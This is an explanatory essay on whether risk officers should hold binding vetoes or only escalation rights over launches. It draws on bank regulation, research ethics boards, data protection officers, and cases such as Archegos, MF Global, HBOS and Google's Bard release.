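# Should a risk officer be able to block a launch? Binding vetoes and escalation-only rights compared

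## How a launch decision is made and where the risk officer stands

A launch decision is the decision to release something into use, such as a new kind of loan, a flight, a rocket or an AI model. Large organisations usually split the work behind it. One group builds the product, sells it and wants it out on time, while a risk officer, who is not accountable for the commercial result, judges what could go wrong. The officer's title and powers vary. Banks employ chief risk officers, space agencies employ safety officers, and the AI developer Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out its safety policy. In some organisations the officer's objection stops the launch, while in others the officer can only take it to executives or the board, who may go ahead anyway.

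The usual arrangement is easiest to see in banking, because bank regulators have written down how a product should reach the market and the role of the chief risk officer.

### From proposal to release

An American national bank that wants to offer a loan it has never sold before can follow *New, Modified, or Expanded Bank Products and Services* (2017), guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal agency that supervises national banks. The guidance also covers an existing loan that a bank starts selling through a phone app, because the delivery channel is new.

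The proposal normally comes from the unit that will sell the loan. Its managers write a business plan with expected costs, an assessment of the competition and a strategy for bringing the loan to market. The plan also sets sales targets, so the unit already has targets to meet at this stage. The OCC also wants the plan to include the warning signs that would lead the bank to withdraw the product and a way of withdrawing it.

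Managers next assess whether the loan fits the bank's strategy, capital and risk appetite, which is the amount and kind of risk the board has agreed to bear. They also consult other departments. The OCC lists thirteen functions, including credit, legal, marketing, information security and independent risk management. It uses the word "consulting" and does not require the risk staff to agree before the launch goes ahead. Supervisory guidance reproduced by Better Regulation, a regulatory information service, goes a little further by having supervisors check that the risk and compliance functions take an appropriate part in approving new products. That could mean that a launch needs their sign-off, or only that they attend the meeting.

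Management makes the decision and the board oversees it. Managers must inform directors of every material new activity and show them the findings, and the board or one of its committees considers whether the product suits the bank's goals and risk appetite. A larger bank may set up a separate risk committee. The OCC envisages that committee including people from the business units and members with expertise in fields such as law, audit and risk management.

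Before release, the bank tests its systems, trains its staff and has risk managers, line managers and senior managers review the new process. After release, it keeps its exposure within a limit, compares results with projections, and changes course or withdraws the product if the results disappoint. Management is responsible for how well all this works, and the OCC holds the board "ultimately responsible" for overseeing management. The risk officer's staff take part at least twice, when managers consult them and when they help review the process before release. The OCC does not specify what happens if they refuse at either point.

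### The three lines

Auditors and regulators call this division of labour the three lines model. Britain's Financial Services Authority noted in 2003 that many firms had adopted "three lines of defence", according to *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026) by Protecht, a company that sells risk software. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) published its own version in 2013, and the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, referred to the model in its 2015 principles for banks. Critics objected that a business must take risks to succeed, not only defend against them. The IIA (2020) dropped the word "defence" when it revised the model.

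In that 2020 text, the IIA puts in the first line the people most directly involved in delivering products or services to clients, including back-office support such as human resources. The second line consists of specialists who bring "expertise, support, monitoring, and challenge" to the management of risk. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management and tells the board whether the organisation's governance and risk management are adequate. In the loan example, the lending unit is first line, the risk officer is second line, and the auditor who later examines whether the bank's approval procedure works is third line.

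Under the model, first-line managers remain responsible for managing risk. The IIA says this holds even where the law requires the risk function to report straight to the board, so a lending unit cannot hand responsibility for its risk to the risk officer. The IIA also describes the second line as "never fully independent from management", whatever the reporting lines, because its advice and challenge form part of management's own decisions. Internal audit keeps its independence by staying out of those decisions, so an auditor who blocked a launch would give up the independence that makes the audit useful. If anyone inside the organisation below the board is to have a veto on grounds of risk, a second-line officer is therefore the natural choice.

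The IIA lists the second line's possible tasks as monitoring, advice, guidance, testing, analysis and reporting. It doesn't mention refusing anything, but it leaves each organisation free to assign roles as it sees fit. On 8 July 2026 the IIA replaced the 2020 paper with a new statement, announced on its page of *Statements of Position*. Mims (2026) reports in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the core structure is the same. Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, welcomes the new wording because it refers to support and expertise, whereas he thinks earlier versions referred to overseeing the first line. However, the 2020 paper already used nearly the same words as the new statement. Marks regards the risk function as "a decision-support function" whose staff may recommend policies, but management and often the board have to approve them.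 Protecht similarly says that the first line makes decisions, the second line improves their quality and the third line gives assurance about how they were made.

A veto doesn't fit that formula, because an officer who can stop a launch is making a decision. But the formula reflects practitioners' opinions about what the second line should be, and bank regulators already expect the second line to oversee the limits within which the business works, as well as advise.

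Risk officers are kept separate from revenue work because evidence about a new product is nearly always incomplete when the launch decision is due, and even an honest manager with a sales target has a reason to interpret the gaps favorably. Stewart (2026), in *When Do You Need a Chief Risk Officer?*, compares this arrangement to the separation of church and state: employees whose daily decisions bring in revenue should stand at some distance from those who check that the decisions stay within the bank's risk limits. The OCC included the same idea in its 2014 "heightened standards" for large banks. According to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2014), a covered bank should keep its front line units, independent risk management and internal audit distinct. One test of whether a unit accountable for a risk belongs to the front line is whether it works to generate revenue or reduce expenses.

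### The chief risk officer

A chief risk officer (CRO) is the senior executive who leads the risk function. The post is fairly new. James Lam, a consultant who held it in the 1990s at companies such as GE Capital Market Services and Fidelity Investments, told the trade publication Banking Dive that the first CROs worked on financial risk and tried to look at credit, interest rate and market risk together. CROs took on operational risk in the mid-1990s, after several well-publicised cases of rogue traders and trading errors. The post gained most of its standing in the past fifteen years or so, partly because of the OCC's 2014 standards.

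In the United States, the Federal Reserve's *Risk Committee Requirement for Bank Holding Companies* (2023) requires any company that owns banks and has $50 billion or more in assets to appoint a chief risk officer (CRO) with experience of risk at large, complex financial firms. (A separate part of the regulation applies from $100 billion.) The CRO oversees the setting of company-wide risk limits and monitors compliance with them. The CRO must also report weaknesses and emerging risks to the board's risk committee, and see that the company resolves the weaknesses in good time. The CRO reports directly to both that committee and the chief executive, and the company must set the CRO's pay consistent with an objective assessment of risk. The committee's chair must be an outsider who has not worked for the company in the previous three years.

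This protects the officer's judgement a good deal, but it doesn't include a right to refuse a particular product. A CRO who monitors the limits can still object that a product would breach one.

Smaller banks have appointed CROs without any such rule. Stewart reports that 54% of banks in Bank Director's 2026 survey had one. The share was 61% among banks with $1 billion to $5 billion in assets and 96% among those with $5 billion to $10 billion, though banks in both groups are far below the federal threshold. In 81% of cases, the CRO reported directly to the chief executive, so the officer is usually separate from the sales staff but works for the person responsible for both profits and risk.

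People in the industry most readily cite Silicon Valley Bank, which had $212 billion in assets and no chief risk officer (CRO) for much of 2022. It collapsed in March 2023 after rising interest rates reduced the value of its securities and depositors ran. Lam told Banking Dive that the bank lacked a strong, independent CRO. The vacancy is suggestive, but it does not prove that a CRO would have saved the bank, because one whom the executives felt free to ignore might have changed nothing.

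Banking Dive reports that people in the industry once saw the chief risk officer (CRO) as holding a veto but have since reconsidered. Eric Holmquist of the consulting firm Capco said that by current thinking the officer should "lead by influence, not by authority". He said that when he was CRO at Customers Bank, he would tell managers that a proposal did not seem to fit the bank's strategy or risk appetite and was likely to trigger a regulatory reaction, and they would reply that they had been coming to the same view. Gale Simons-Poole, the CRO of the lender BHG Financial, conceded that an officer who speaks up will not always win, but thought that dissent makes everyone think more broadly.

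This evidence comes from a few consultants and officers, and the managers in Holmquist's story already half agreed with him, so influence was bound to look sufficient. The harder case is a management team that understands the objection and still wants to launch. Lam saw some value in formal protection. When he chaired the risk committee at E*Trade Bank, he sought a written rule that the chief executive could not hire or fire the CRO, or change the CRO's pay, without the committee's approval. Such a rule makes it safer for the CRO to object but doesn't settle what effect the objection has on the launch.

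American regulators are handing more of these choices back to the banks. In December 2025 the OCC (2025) proposed raising the asset threshold for its heightened standards from $50 billion to $700 billion. Orrick's *OCC moves to raise asset threshold for heightened oversight* (2026) reports that, by the OCC's figures, this would cut the number of covered banks from 38 to eight. Sanneh's *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks* (2026) reports that a recent joint rule of the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation also makes it harder for examiners to issue formal criticism and gives banks more of the responsibility for managing risk. If outside examiners catch fewer problems, more will depend on what a bank's own risk officer can do.

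### Launches that are hard to reverse

The risk officer's powers matter more when the organisation can't reverse a launch. The OCC wants banks to prepare for reversal, with an exit strategy in the business plan, another for a failed or flawed implementation, and monitoring after release that can trigger an exit. If a bank caps lending under a new loan product at $50 million for the first six months, and in the worst plausible case a fifth of the money is never repaid, launching over the risk officer's objection puts $10 million at stake. The officer can also reopen the argument with actual default figures before anyone raises the cap. Even then, the exit is only partial, because the bank can stop selling the loan but must honour the contracts it has signed.

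Once a rocket has left the pad, the decision to launch it cannot be reversed, and the people on the ground can only choose among the outcomes that remain. An aircraft can turn round or divert while it has fuel and a runway within reach. Whether an AI model's release can be reversed depends on its form. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one whose weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, outsiders have already downloaded. Switching a model off also does not undo what people have already done with it.

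An objection to an irreversible launch has to take effect beforehand to make any difference to it. A right to go to the board is little use if the board meets on Thursday and the rocket launches on Tuesday. Delay has drawbacks, and an officer who can stop bad launches can also stop good ones, but executives can usually return to a launch they have only postponed. An organisation that releases things it cannot recall therefore has to decide in advance what happens when the risk officer objects and the business wants to go ahead.

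## What makes a veto binding

When a risk officer objects and the business still wants to go ahead, an organisation can give the objection one of five effects. The table shows each effect for a launch due on Tuesday, in which the officer objects on Monday and the board meets on Thursday.

| Right | What the officer can do | What happens to the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Right to be consulted | Give an opinion before the decision | Managers hear the opinion and may launch on Tuesday |
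| Escalation-only right | Take the objection to a higher decision-maker | Managers may launch on Tuesday unless the higher decision-maker steps in first |
| Suspensive hold | Delay the launch until a higher body has considered the objection | Nobody launches on Tuesday, but managers may go ahead after Thursday's meeting unless the board forbids it |
| Overridable veto | Block the launch unless a named person or body sets the block aside by a stated procedure | Nobody launches until that person or body acts, which could be on Monday night or never |
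| Binding veto | Block the launch, with nobody inside the organisation able to set the block aside for that launch | Managers change the product until the officer agrees, or drop it |

A hold and an overridable veto differ most when the higher body can't decide. If the board discusses the objection on Thursday and reaches no conclusion, a hold ends, but a veto still blocks the launch. However, an overridable veto can delay a launch less than a hold does. If the chief executive can override it alone by signing a form on Monday evening, the product can still go out on Tuesday as planned.

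None of these rights lets the officer order a launch. If the business and the officer must both agree to a launch, either can block it, and the arrangement is a mutual veto.

### Four tests

Organisations rarely use these terms, and a word such as "sign-off" could describe several rows of the table. Four tests place a real arrangement.

The default test is whether the launch goes ahead if the officer refuses, the managers insist and nobody else acts. If it does, the officer has at most an escalation-only right. The override test is about who can set the objection aside. If someone inside the organisation can, any veto the officer has is overridable. The scope test is about which launches and reasons the right covers, and who decides whether a particular case falls within it. The dismissal test is about who can remove the officer or pick a different reviewer next time.

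The default and override tests determine an arrangement's place in the table. Scope and dismissal don't change that place, but they affect how much power the right gives the officer. A binding veto may cover very few decisions, or the chief executive may be able to replace the officer who holds it.

A seat on the committee that approves launches does not by itself give a risk officer a veto. If the committee has seven members and decides by majority, the officer has one vote and can lose six to one.

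### Rules that stop the launch

In the United States, an ethics committee called an institutional review board (IRB) reviews research on people before it starts. Under the federal regulations in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), a university's officials can refuse a study that the board has approved, but they "may not approve the research if it has not been approved" by the board. The university and its board can therefore each veto a study. eCFR's *Review by institution* contains the same rule for research that the Food and Drug Administration regulates.

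If the scientists and the review board disagree, the study does not start. When a federal agency supports the research, the scientists must wait until the university has certified the board's approval. Approval takes a majority of the members present, so a five-to-five vote blocks the study. A single experienced member can approve a low-risk study, but only the full board can refuse one, and it must give written reasons and let the scientists respond.

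Nobody at the university can override the board's refusal. The head of a federal agency can waive the rules for a study or a class of studies, provided the substitute procedures are consistent with the Belmont Report, a statement of ethical principles for research. The agency must normally give advance notice and publish a justification. Because the agency head is outside the university, the board's veto is still binding within it. But the rules also cover research by an agency's own staff, and there the person who can grant the waiver runs the organisation, so the board's veto can be overridden from within.

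The scope is narrower than the strong wording suggests. The rules exempt many surveys and most research on ordinary teaching methods, and agency heads have the final say on whether the rules cover a particular activity. The board weighs the risks to participants but should not consider the long-range effects of applying the findings, so it would have no ground for refusing a study only because it feared the findings would be misused later.

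The rules offer little protection against dismissal. A board needs at least five members, including one with no other tie to the institution, but the membership rules don't restrict who may remove them. An institution can also use an independent board, which it doesn't run. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that independent boards reviewed 25% of research on certain investigational drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021. A company can't dismiss an independent board's members, but if it can take its next study elsewhere, a board that wants the work has some reason to be accommodating.

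Drug factories have a similar check on each batch. Under eCFR's *Responsibilities of quality control unit*, every manufacturer must have a unit with the "responsibility and authority to approve or reject" ingredients, packaging, labels and finished drugs. The unit also approves or rejects procedures that affect a drug's strength or purity, and products made under contract by another company. eCFR's *Production record review* requires the unit to review and approve all production records. A company that shipped a batch after the unit refused to approve it would therefore lack an approval that the regulations require.

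The override test is harder to apply to the drug rule. The ethics rules expressly forbid officials to approve what the board has not approved, but the drug rule has no such provision. It gives the authority to the quality unit and names nobody above it, so the natural reading is that the unit's veto is binding and a plant manager who overrules it breaks the regulation. But the rule does not limit who may dismiss the unit's staff, so a manager who can't overrule them may still be able to replace them.

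### A veto with a way round it

German banks work under a rule that includes a procedure for overriding the objection. It concerns individual loans, whereas the American guidance described earlier concerns new types of loan. The rule is part of the minimum requirements for risk management (MaRisk) issued by the German financial regulator, BaFin, which published a new version on 30 June 2026. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *BaFin's 9th revision of the MaRisk* (2026), the requirements no longer apply to banks that the European Central Bank supervises directly. The new version took effect immediately, but according to Bundesbank and BaFin's *Die 10. MaRisk* (2026), banks have until 1 January 2027 to meet any added requirements.

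BaFin's *MaRisk* (2026) requires banks to separate the front office, which brings in loans, from the back office, which gives a second opinion on them. This separation extends up to and including the managing directors. A loan with significant risk needs an approving vote from each office. If a committee decides, the bank must set the majorities so that the other members can't outvote the back office.

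The back office must at least check that the case for the loan is plausible and that the amount and form are defensible, but it does not have to repeat the front office's analysis. The person voting must have access to all the important documents. The bank's risk control function monitors and reports risks but does not hold this vote.

Suppose the front office wants to lend a builder €5 million and the back office votes no, because repayment depends on flats that nobody has bought yet. The bank's own rules must then provide for either refusing the loan or passing the decision to someone with more authority. Either way, the front office cannot pay out the money on its own vote, so the default is a block. Where the bank has chosen escalation, the back office holds an overridable veto, because the loan waits until someone higher up approves it.

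Even where the bank has chosen refusal, a managing director may decide alone on loans within a personal lending limit, and may go against the votes. The bank must then highlight the decision in its risk report. This power doesn't pass automatically to a deputy below the level of managing director. The builder can therefore still get the €5 million, but a named director has to take the decision, and readers of the risk report will see it.

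The rule's scope depends heavily on the bank, which decides which loans carry too little risk to need a second vote. BaFin expects these usually to include standardised retail loans. Banks can also skip the second vote on many loans that third parties initiate. Very small banks, with balance sheets below €1 billion, can drop the two-vote requirement if the managing directors handle the risky loans themselves. If a bank makes 1,000 loans a year and classes 900 as low-risk, the back office can veto only the other 100. Reclassifying 50 of those as low-risk would halve that number without anyone overruling the back office, although a supervisor could object to the classification.

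### Independence without a block

Data protection officers in the European Union have strong protection but no power to stop anything. *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), tasks them with informing, advising and monitoring. Its Article 38, *Position of the data protection officer*, requires organisations to involve the officer "properly and in a timely manner" in every issue relating to personal data. Nobody may instruct officers how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise them for doing it.

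Suppose a retailer plans an app that tracks where its customers go, and its data protection officer believes the tracking is unlawful. Under guidelines from WP29, a group of the EU's national data protection regulators, the officer should be able to put the dissent to the people making the decision and to the highest level of management. If the retailer doesn't follow the advice, it should record its reasons as good practice. But the officer's autonomy does not include decision-making powers beyond the tasks in the GDPR, and the retailer remains responsible for obeying the law. The officer's right is escalation-only because management can still launch the app on schedule after hearing the objection.

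The EU's own institutions follow a parallel law that protects their data protection officers even more. *Role of the Data Protection Officers in EU institutions* (2025), guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), explains that an institution needs the EDPS's consent to dismiss its officer. The officer may also report any concern to the EDPS without telling the institution. But these officers have no general power to decide either.

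An organisation can add a delay of its own. Thomas Helbing, a German lawyer, recommends in *Position of the Data Protection Officer* that new uses of personal data start only after the officer has had a set period to review them. This resembles a suspensive hold, except that it ends when the period runs out, whether or not a higher body has considered the matter. Helbing also points out that failing to involve the officer properly can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover. The fine doesn't apply to a company that hears the officer and then disagrees.

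The riskiest uses also face a check from outside the organisation. Legal Guide's *High Risk Holders* explains that a company must consult the regulator before it starts if its own assessment shows that the risk would be high without measures to reduce it. A regulator that thinks the plan would break the law has eight weeks, or longer in complex cases, to give written advice, and may also use its legal powers. At that point the regulator, rather than the company, could block the retailer's app.

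### When practice and paper differ

Economists distinguish formal authority, the official right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. The four tests mostly measure formal authority. Two cases show how much formal and real authority can differ.

If a company can't launch a product without its safety director's signature, the director has a binding veto under the default and override tests, even if they haven't withheld a signature in ten years. That record doesn't prove that the director would sign off on any launch, though outsiders might suspect it.

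Some research ethics committees rarely reject applications but often suggest or request changes. *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)* covers 138 applications, none of which the committee rejected. It approved 76 without further recommendations, gave 59 provisional approval with suggested improvements, and sent back three for reconsideration, one of which the applicants never resubmitted. *Regulatory, scientific, and ethical issues arising from institutional activity* reports that an Italian committee rejected only 20 of 822 protocols between 2014 and 2018 but asked for revisions to 374. By contrast, *Latent variable modeling and its implications for institutional review board review* describes a board that did not approve 56 of 221 proposals over five years.

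Non-approval rates therefore ranged from zero to about a quarter. The committees worked in different settings and may have counted outcomes differently, so these rates are a poor measure of their power. The revisions are more informative, because a researcher who needs approval has a strong reason to accept the changes a committee asks for. The power to refuse can reshape a study even if the committee never uses it. But some revisions are only paperwork. Legal and administrative changes were among the main reasons for revisions in Italy, alongside patient consent and privacy, and the committee classed 168 of the 374 revisions as major.

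An investigator would need the drafts as well as the signatures to judge whether the safety director's veto works. If engineers redesigned a valve after the director's questions, or abandoned a product because they expected a refusal, the veto was working. If the director signs each file the day it arrives and nothing ever changes, the veto provides no real check, even though it is formally binding. This may not be the director's fault, since no one can use a veto well if a thousand pages arrive only an hour before the deadline.

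Managers may follow a director's advice every time for ten years even if the director's signature isn't required and the director has only a right to be consulted. They could ignore the advice tomorrow, but the director may in effect be deciding which products launch, because managers trust the director's judgement or fear what a court would make of a written warning. Or the director may have learned to recommend only what managers already want. To tell these explanations apart, we need cases where managers believed in a profitable launch and gave it up because the director objected.

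If there are many such cases, the adviser has more real authority than a director who signs everything. But that authority depends on managers continuing to defer. They could stop under a new chief executive, or when a launch is worth far more than any before it, without changing any rules. In the same situation, a director who had always signed could refuse for the first time. Because the company requires that signature, the managers would then have to break the rule or find another director.

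## How escalation works and how objections come to be overruled

An officer with an escalation-only right depends on other people. Somebody has to notice a problem, decide that it is serious enough to report, and choose whom to tell. Someone has usually shortened the message by the time it reaches an executive or the board, who need time to consider it before the launch. They then make a decision, and somebody records it and the reasons for it. An objection can fail at any of these steps, and at most of them it can fail without anyone overruling the officer.

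Investigators and reporters have described such failures at three financial firms and at Google. The financial firms were deciding how much risk to carry, not whether to release a product on a certain day, but their managers also went ahead despite officers' warnings.

### Noticing a problem and judging how serious it is

Banks set risk limits partly so that nobody has to be especially alert to notice trouble. The Swiss bank Credit Suisse had such limits and still lost about $5.5 billion when Archegos Capital Management defaulted in March 2021. Archegos, which invested the fortune of former hedge fund manager Bill Hwang, bet on share prices through swaps, contracts that gave it the gains and losses on shares it didn't own. Credit Suisse required only a small deposit, or margin, to cover losses. According to the bank's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which a committee of its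 directors commissioned from the law firm Paul, Weiss, the bank's systems had flagged the danger for about a year.

Archegos was watched by a first-line team inside the business that served hedge funds and by a second-line credit risk team, which set limits on what the bank could lose if Archegos failed. One of those limits was $20 million, and by August 2020 the calculated exposure was almost $530 million. Both teams had distrusted the exposure calculation since the bank changed its method in January, so they discounted the breach. But a separate estimate of the loss in a severe stock market crash had reached $828 million in July, against a limit of $250 million.

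The business responded by asking the bank to judge Archegos by an easier test, a "Bad Week" in the markets instead of a crash, because the shares were in large companies and the bank could end the swaps at a day's notice. The second line agreed, but even on this test Archegos was at nearly twice its limit. In early 2021 the second line lowered its credit rating of Archegos and raised both limits, to $50 million and $500 million. The increase to $50 million exceeded the bank's guidance for a client with that rating, so it needed approval from the investment bank's chief risk officer, who gave it.

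A breach of a risk limit is supposed to make someone act. If the people responsible for acting can also change the limit, they can shrink the breach without reducing the risk.

Some junior staff judged the problem correctly. The second-line analyst who covered Archegos told his supervisor that a salesperson was running the first-line team and learning the job as he went. The salesperson had previously handled Archegos as a client and was still its main contact at the bank. The analyst and his supervisor agreed that the team was not managing the risk properly. When they raised this with the team again, its staff said they were making progress.

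### Choosing whom to tell

The analyst's superiors could take the matter to a committee that Credit Suisse had set up after another fund's default cost the bank $214 million in March 2020. The committee's job was to examine clients who brought in little revenue for the risk they posed, and the investment bank's chief risk officer was one of its two chairs. At the second line's request, the committee discussed Archegos at its first meeting, in September 2020. The head of the first-line team said that the business and the risk staff had already agreed on what to do. The committee set no deadline and didn't discuss Archegos again for almost six months.

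By 8 March 2021 Archegos had positions of about $20 billion with the bank, four times as much as the next largest client in the same business. The committee decided to press for stricter margin terms, and to ask for an extra $250 million if Archegos had not responded by the middle of the following week. The terms the bank had already proposed would have required about $1.3 billion at once. Nobody at the meeting could later remember where the $250 million figure came from, and the bank never collected the money.

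The committee's rules made matters worse, because members were to refer a case to more senior executives only if they couldn't agree among themselves, and risk staff rarely pressed a disagreement with the business. Warnings about Archegos therefore stopped at the committee. Neither the head of the investment bank nor the group's chief risk officer recalled hearing of Archegos before the evening of 24 March, two days before the default. Fortune (2021) quotes the chief executive, Thomas Gottstein, as telling reporters that Archegos "was discussed, but it was not escalated".

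More formal power might not have helped. Around February 2021 the two risk teams told the staff who handled margin to pay Archegos nothing unless both the business and the second line explicitly approved, which gave each side a veto over payments. Between 11 and 19 March Archegos asked for $2.4 billion of its excess margin back, and both sides approved all of it. The bank may have been obliged to return the money, but it didn't use its right to demand new margin on three days' notice.

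Senior risk staff had by then adopted much of the business's reasoning. The second line had argued for a temporary exception to one limit, saying that Archegos was a "significant relationship" and that a sudden demand for margin could damage it. When the second line did ask for $1 billion more in margin, the business refused to pass on the demand, and the bank settled for $500 million. BNN Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Claws Back Pay as It Faults Staff for Archegos* reports that the bank later removed nine executives and recovered about $70 million in pay. The executives came from both the business and the risk function.

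The investigators worked for the bank's own board, and their account has gaps. *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse’s Archegos mess* points out that they never mention the committee whose job was to pass important risks from the divisions up to the executive board. Someone on that committee may also have had a chance to escalate.

### Shortening the message and running out of time

Executives who approve dozens of launches can't read every review in full, so someone summarises the reviews for them. A reviewer might write that a product should not launch because it gives dangerous advice. If the summary lists "inaccurate advice" as the fourth of nine risks, the executives learn that the advice can be wrong but not that the reviewer wanted to stop the launch.

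Former and current Google employees disagree with the company about whether something like this happened before it released its chatbot Bard in March 2023. Google was trying to catch up with OpenAI, which had released ChatGPT the previous November. Jen Gennai led the group that reviewed products against Google's published AI principles. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), which carries Bloomberg's reporting, says that Gennai overruled members of her group who judged Bard not ready because it could cause harm. One employee who tried Bard before the launch found that its instructions for landing a plane would regularly cause a crash. According to Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, two reviewers tried to stop the release.

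Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. She said she "added to the list of potential risks from the reviewers" and sent the result to senior leaders in product, research and business. They approved a limited, experimental launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. In Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, an anonymous former employee alleges that Gennai edited the reviewers' responses before escalating the product. Google answered that these were old claims from a single former employee and gave an inaccurate picture of how it launches AI products.

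In both accounts, Gennai changed the document and other people approved the launch. It is unclear whether those people knew that the reviewers had advised against it. Gennai's statement, as Bloomberg quotes it, covers the risks but not the reviewers' conclusion. Her additions could even have strengthened the case for waiting. Comparing the reviewers' text with the one the leaders received would quickly show whether the leaders had been told of the reviewers' advice.

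Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, except for some categories such as work on biometrics or children. On this evidence, the reviewers had at most a right to be consulted, and Gennai chose what to escalate.

They were also under time pressure. Google's leaders had declared a "code red" in December 2022. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) cites a New York Times report that the company then proposed a "green lane" to shorten its assessment of possible harms. That month Gennai told her group that products would still need a full score on child safety, but that 80 or 85% might be enough for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias.

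A faster review can be a good one if the company puts more people on it. The former employee who spoke to Fox Business described a less orderly process, in which reviews had no deadline unless somebody said a launch was coming, and a request could wait a long time with a colleague who was out of the office. Reviewers could ask a product team to run tests, but the team could refuse.

If the launch date is fixed, each day lost at lower levels leaves executives less time to decide. Suppose a product is due to launch in twelve days and the review takes ten, which leaves the executives two days. If the product team offers a fix on the eleventh day, nobody can test it properly before the launch. An officer who can only escalate then has to persuade the executives that the risk is real and also that the date should move.

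### When the board hears the objection and disagrees

At MF Global, an American futures broker that filed for bankruptcy on 31 October 2011, the warning did reach the top of the firm. Its chief executive, Jon Corzine, had tried to restore its profits by buying the bonds of financially troubled European governments, including Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain. The firm used the bonds as collateral for loans that ran until the bonds matured, and accounting rules let it book a profit immediately. But it would bear the loss if a government defaulted, and it might need a lot of cash at short notice if the bonds fell in price.

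Michael Roseman, the firm's chief risk officer, described his powers to Congress in *Statement of Michael K. Roseman* (2012). He compared the firm's positions with limits based on the board's risk appetite, and an escalation policy took serious breaches to senior managers and ultimately to the board. He also had to present the executives' requests for higher limits, including requests he disagreed with. Executives needed the board's approval for the largest positions, but Roseman could only escalate his objections, not refuse approval himself.

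In the summer of 2010 Roseman voiced his doubts to Corzine, and the two agreed on a limit of $1 billion. By mid-September the positions had grown to between $1.5 billion and $2 billion, and Roseman said that any further increase would have to go to the board. The directors approved $4 billion, according to the House subcommittee that investigated the collapse (U.S. House of Representatives, 2012). By late October the firm was close to that limit, and the executives asked Roseman to present a request for $4.75 billion.

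He presented it in November, along with his own analysis of what would happen if every lender demanded more cash at the same time. Some directors doubted that trouble would come from all the countries and all the lenders at once. After a debate, the board approved the request on condition that it review the limits early in 2011.

By then Corzine was already looking to replace Roseman. The House investigators found that he had hired a search firm to find a new chief risk officer in September, the month of the first board decision. In November Corzine told Roseman to report to the chief operating officer, a long-standing colleague of Corzine's, instead of directly to the board. (In his own statement, Roseman said that he had reported to the chief executive and briefed the board regularly.) The firm replaced him in January. Fox Business' *Ex-MF Global Risk Officer Says Ousted After Warnings*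 quotes him as saying that his views on risk "certainly played a factor". The timing is consistent with his account but doesn't prove Corzine's motive.

His successor, Michael Stockman, at first supported the strategy. In March 2011 he backed a temporary limit of $5.8 billion and called the trade "a unique opportunity in the capital markets". In June he conditionally supported a limit of $8.5 billion. As European markets worsened in July, he opposed any further increase and recommended trades to offset some of the risk. The board thought these trades too expensive. In August it capped the portfolio and waited for the bonds to mature. The firm's net position was then about $7.4 billion, or four and a half times its equity.

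Stockman initially favoured the trade but was worried within six months, so Roseman's objections probably weren't due to unusual timidity. Still, the directors' decision in November 2010 looks less reckless than the collapse makes it seem. According to the House Financial Services Committee's staff memo *Oversight and Investigations Subcommittee Hearing on “The Collapse of MF Global”* (2012), Roseman was uncomfortable with a position above $2 billion and thought it should not exceed $4 billion. The board overruled him and approved a limit $750 million above that ceiling. It approved a further $3.75 billion after he left.

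The directors also had to consider Corzine, who chaired the board and ran the firm. In June 2011, while they met without management, he said outside the room that if they didn't think he was the "right guy", perhaps they should find someone else. Stockman heard from a colleague that Corzine repeated this to the directors in August. A board in that position could lose its chief executive by siding with the risk officer, so it has more to consider than two forecasts about European bonds.

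Roseman blamed the firm's failure on how it governed concentrated positions, the resistance to his stress scenarios, and a shortage of capital and cash, rather than on a lack of information. Clearer reports to the board would therefore have done little. Somebody would have needed the power to cap the position at $4 billion while the directors remained unconvinced.

### What goes into the minutes

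Paul Moore was head of group regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS from 2002 to 2005, and people still disagreed years later about what he had told the board. According to *Crosby resigns from FSA following HBOS allegations*, his job was to monitor whether executives followed the regulator's rules, and he reported to the finance director. He could warn the board, which amounts to an escalation-only right.

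HBOS nearly failed in the financial crisis, and its rival Lloyds TSB took it over. In early 2009 Moore sent a memo to the parliamentary committee investigating the banks. Fraser quotes his claim that he told the board to slow down but "was prevented from having this properly minuted by the CFO". Moore also said that the chief executive, Sir James Crosby, had dismissed him. The BBC reports that, according to the bank, Moore lost his post in a restructuring and his replacement, a banker with 20 years' experience, reported directly to the chief executive. Property Week reports that Crosby's successor and the former chairman both denied ignoring warnings.

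KPMG investigated Moore's claims and found no "smoking gun", according to The Independent. But the regulator had its own concerns and had told HBOS in 2004 to hold more capital. Crosby resigned from the regulator's board after the memo became public.

The bank's later troubles support Moore's view that it was growing too fast, but they don't establish what he said in the boardroom or why he lost his job. A two-line minute giving his advice and the directors' reason for rejecting it would have settled what he said. According to Moore, his own boss kept such a record out of the minutes. An organisation can guard against that by letting the risk officer file an objection with the board's secretary, in the officer's own words, without anyone else's approval.

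### Routine overruling

Executives are supposed to weigh things that a risk officer doesn't, so overruling an objection is not a failure in itself. Overruling becomes routine when decision-makers habitually set objections aside without finding anything in the particular case that answers them. The obvious measure is the overruling rate, the share of formal objections after which the launch goes ahead unchanged, but it is easy to misread.

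Suppose an officer reviews 100 launches in a year and objects to 20, and the executives overrule 18 of those objections, or 90%. The executives may be captured, meaning they have come to see every launch as the business unit does. Or the officer may object whenever anything could conceivably go wrong, in which case the executives are right to overrule most of the objections.

At another company the officer objects to two launches and the executives uphold both objections, so the override rate is zero. Perhaps the product teams consult the officer early and fix problems before the formal review. Or perhaps the officer had 18 more doubts and kept quiet, having learned that objecting achieves nothing and makes enemies. Google staff who worked on ethics told Bloomberg that speaking up had become futile.

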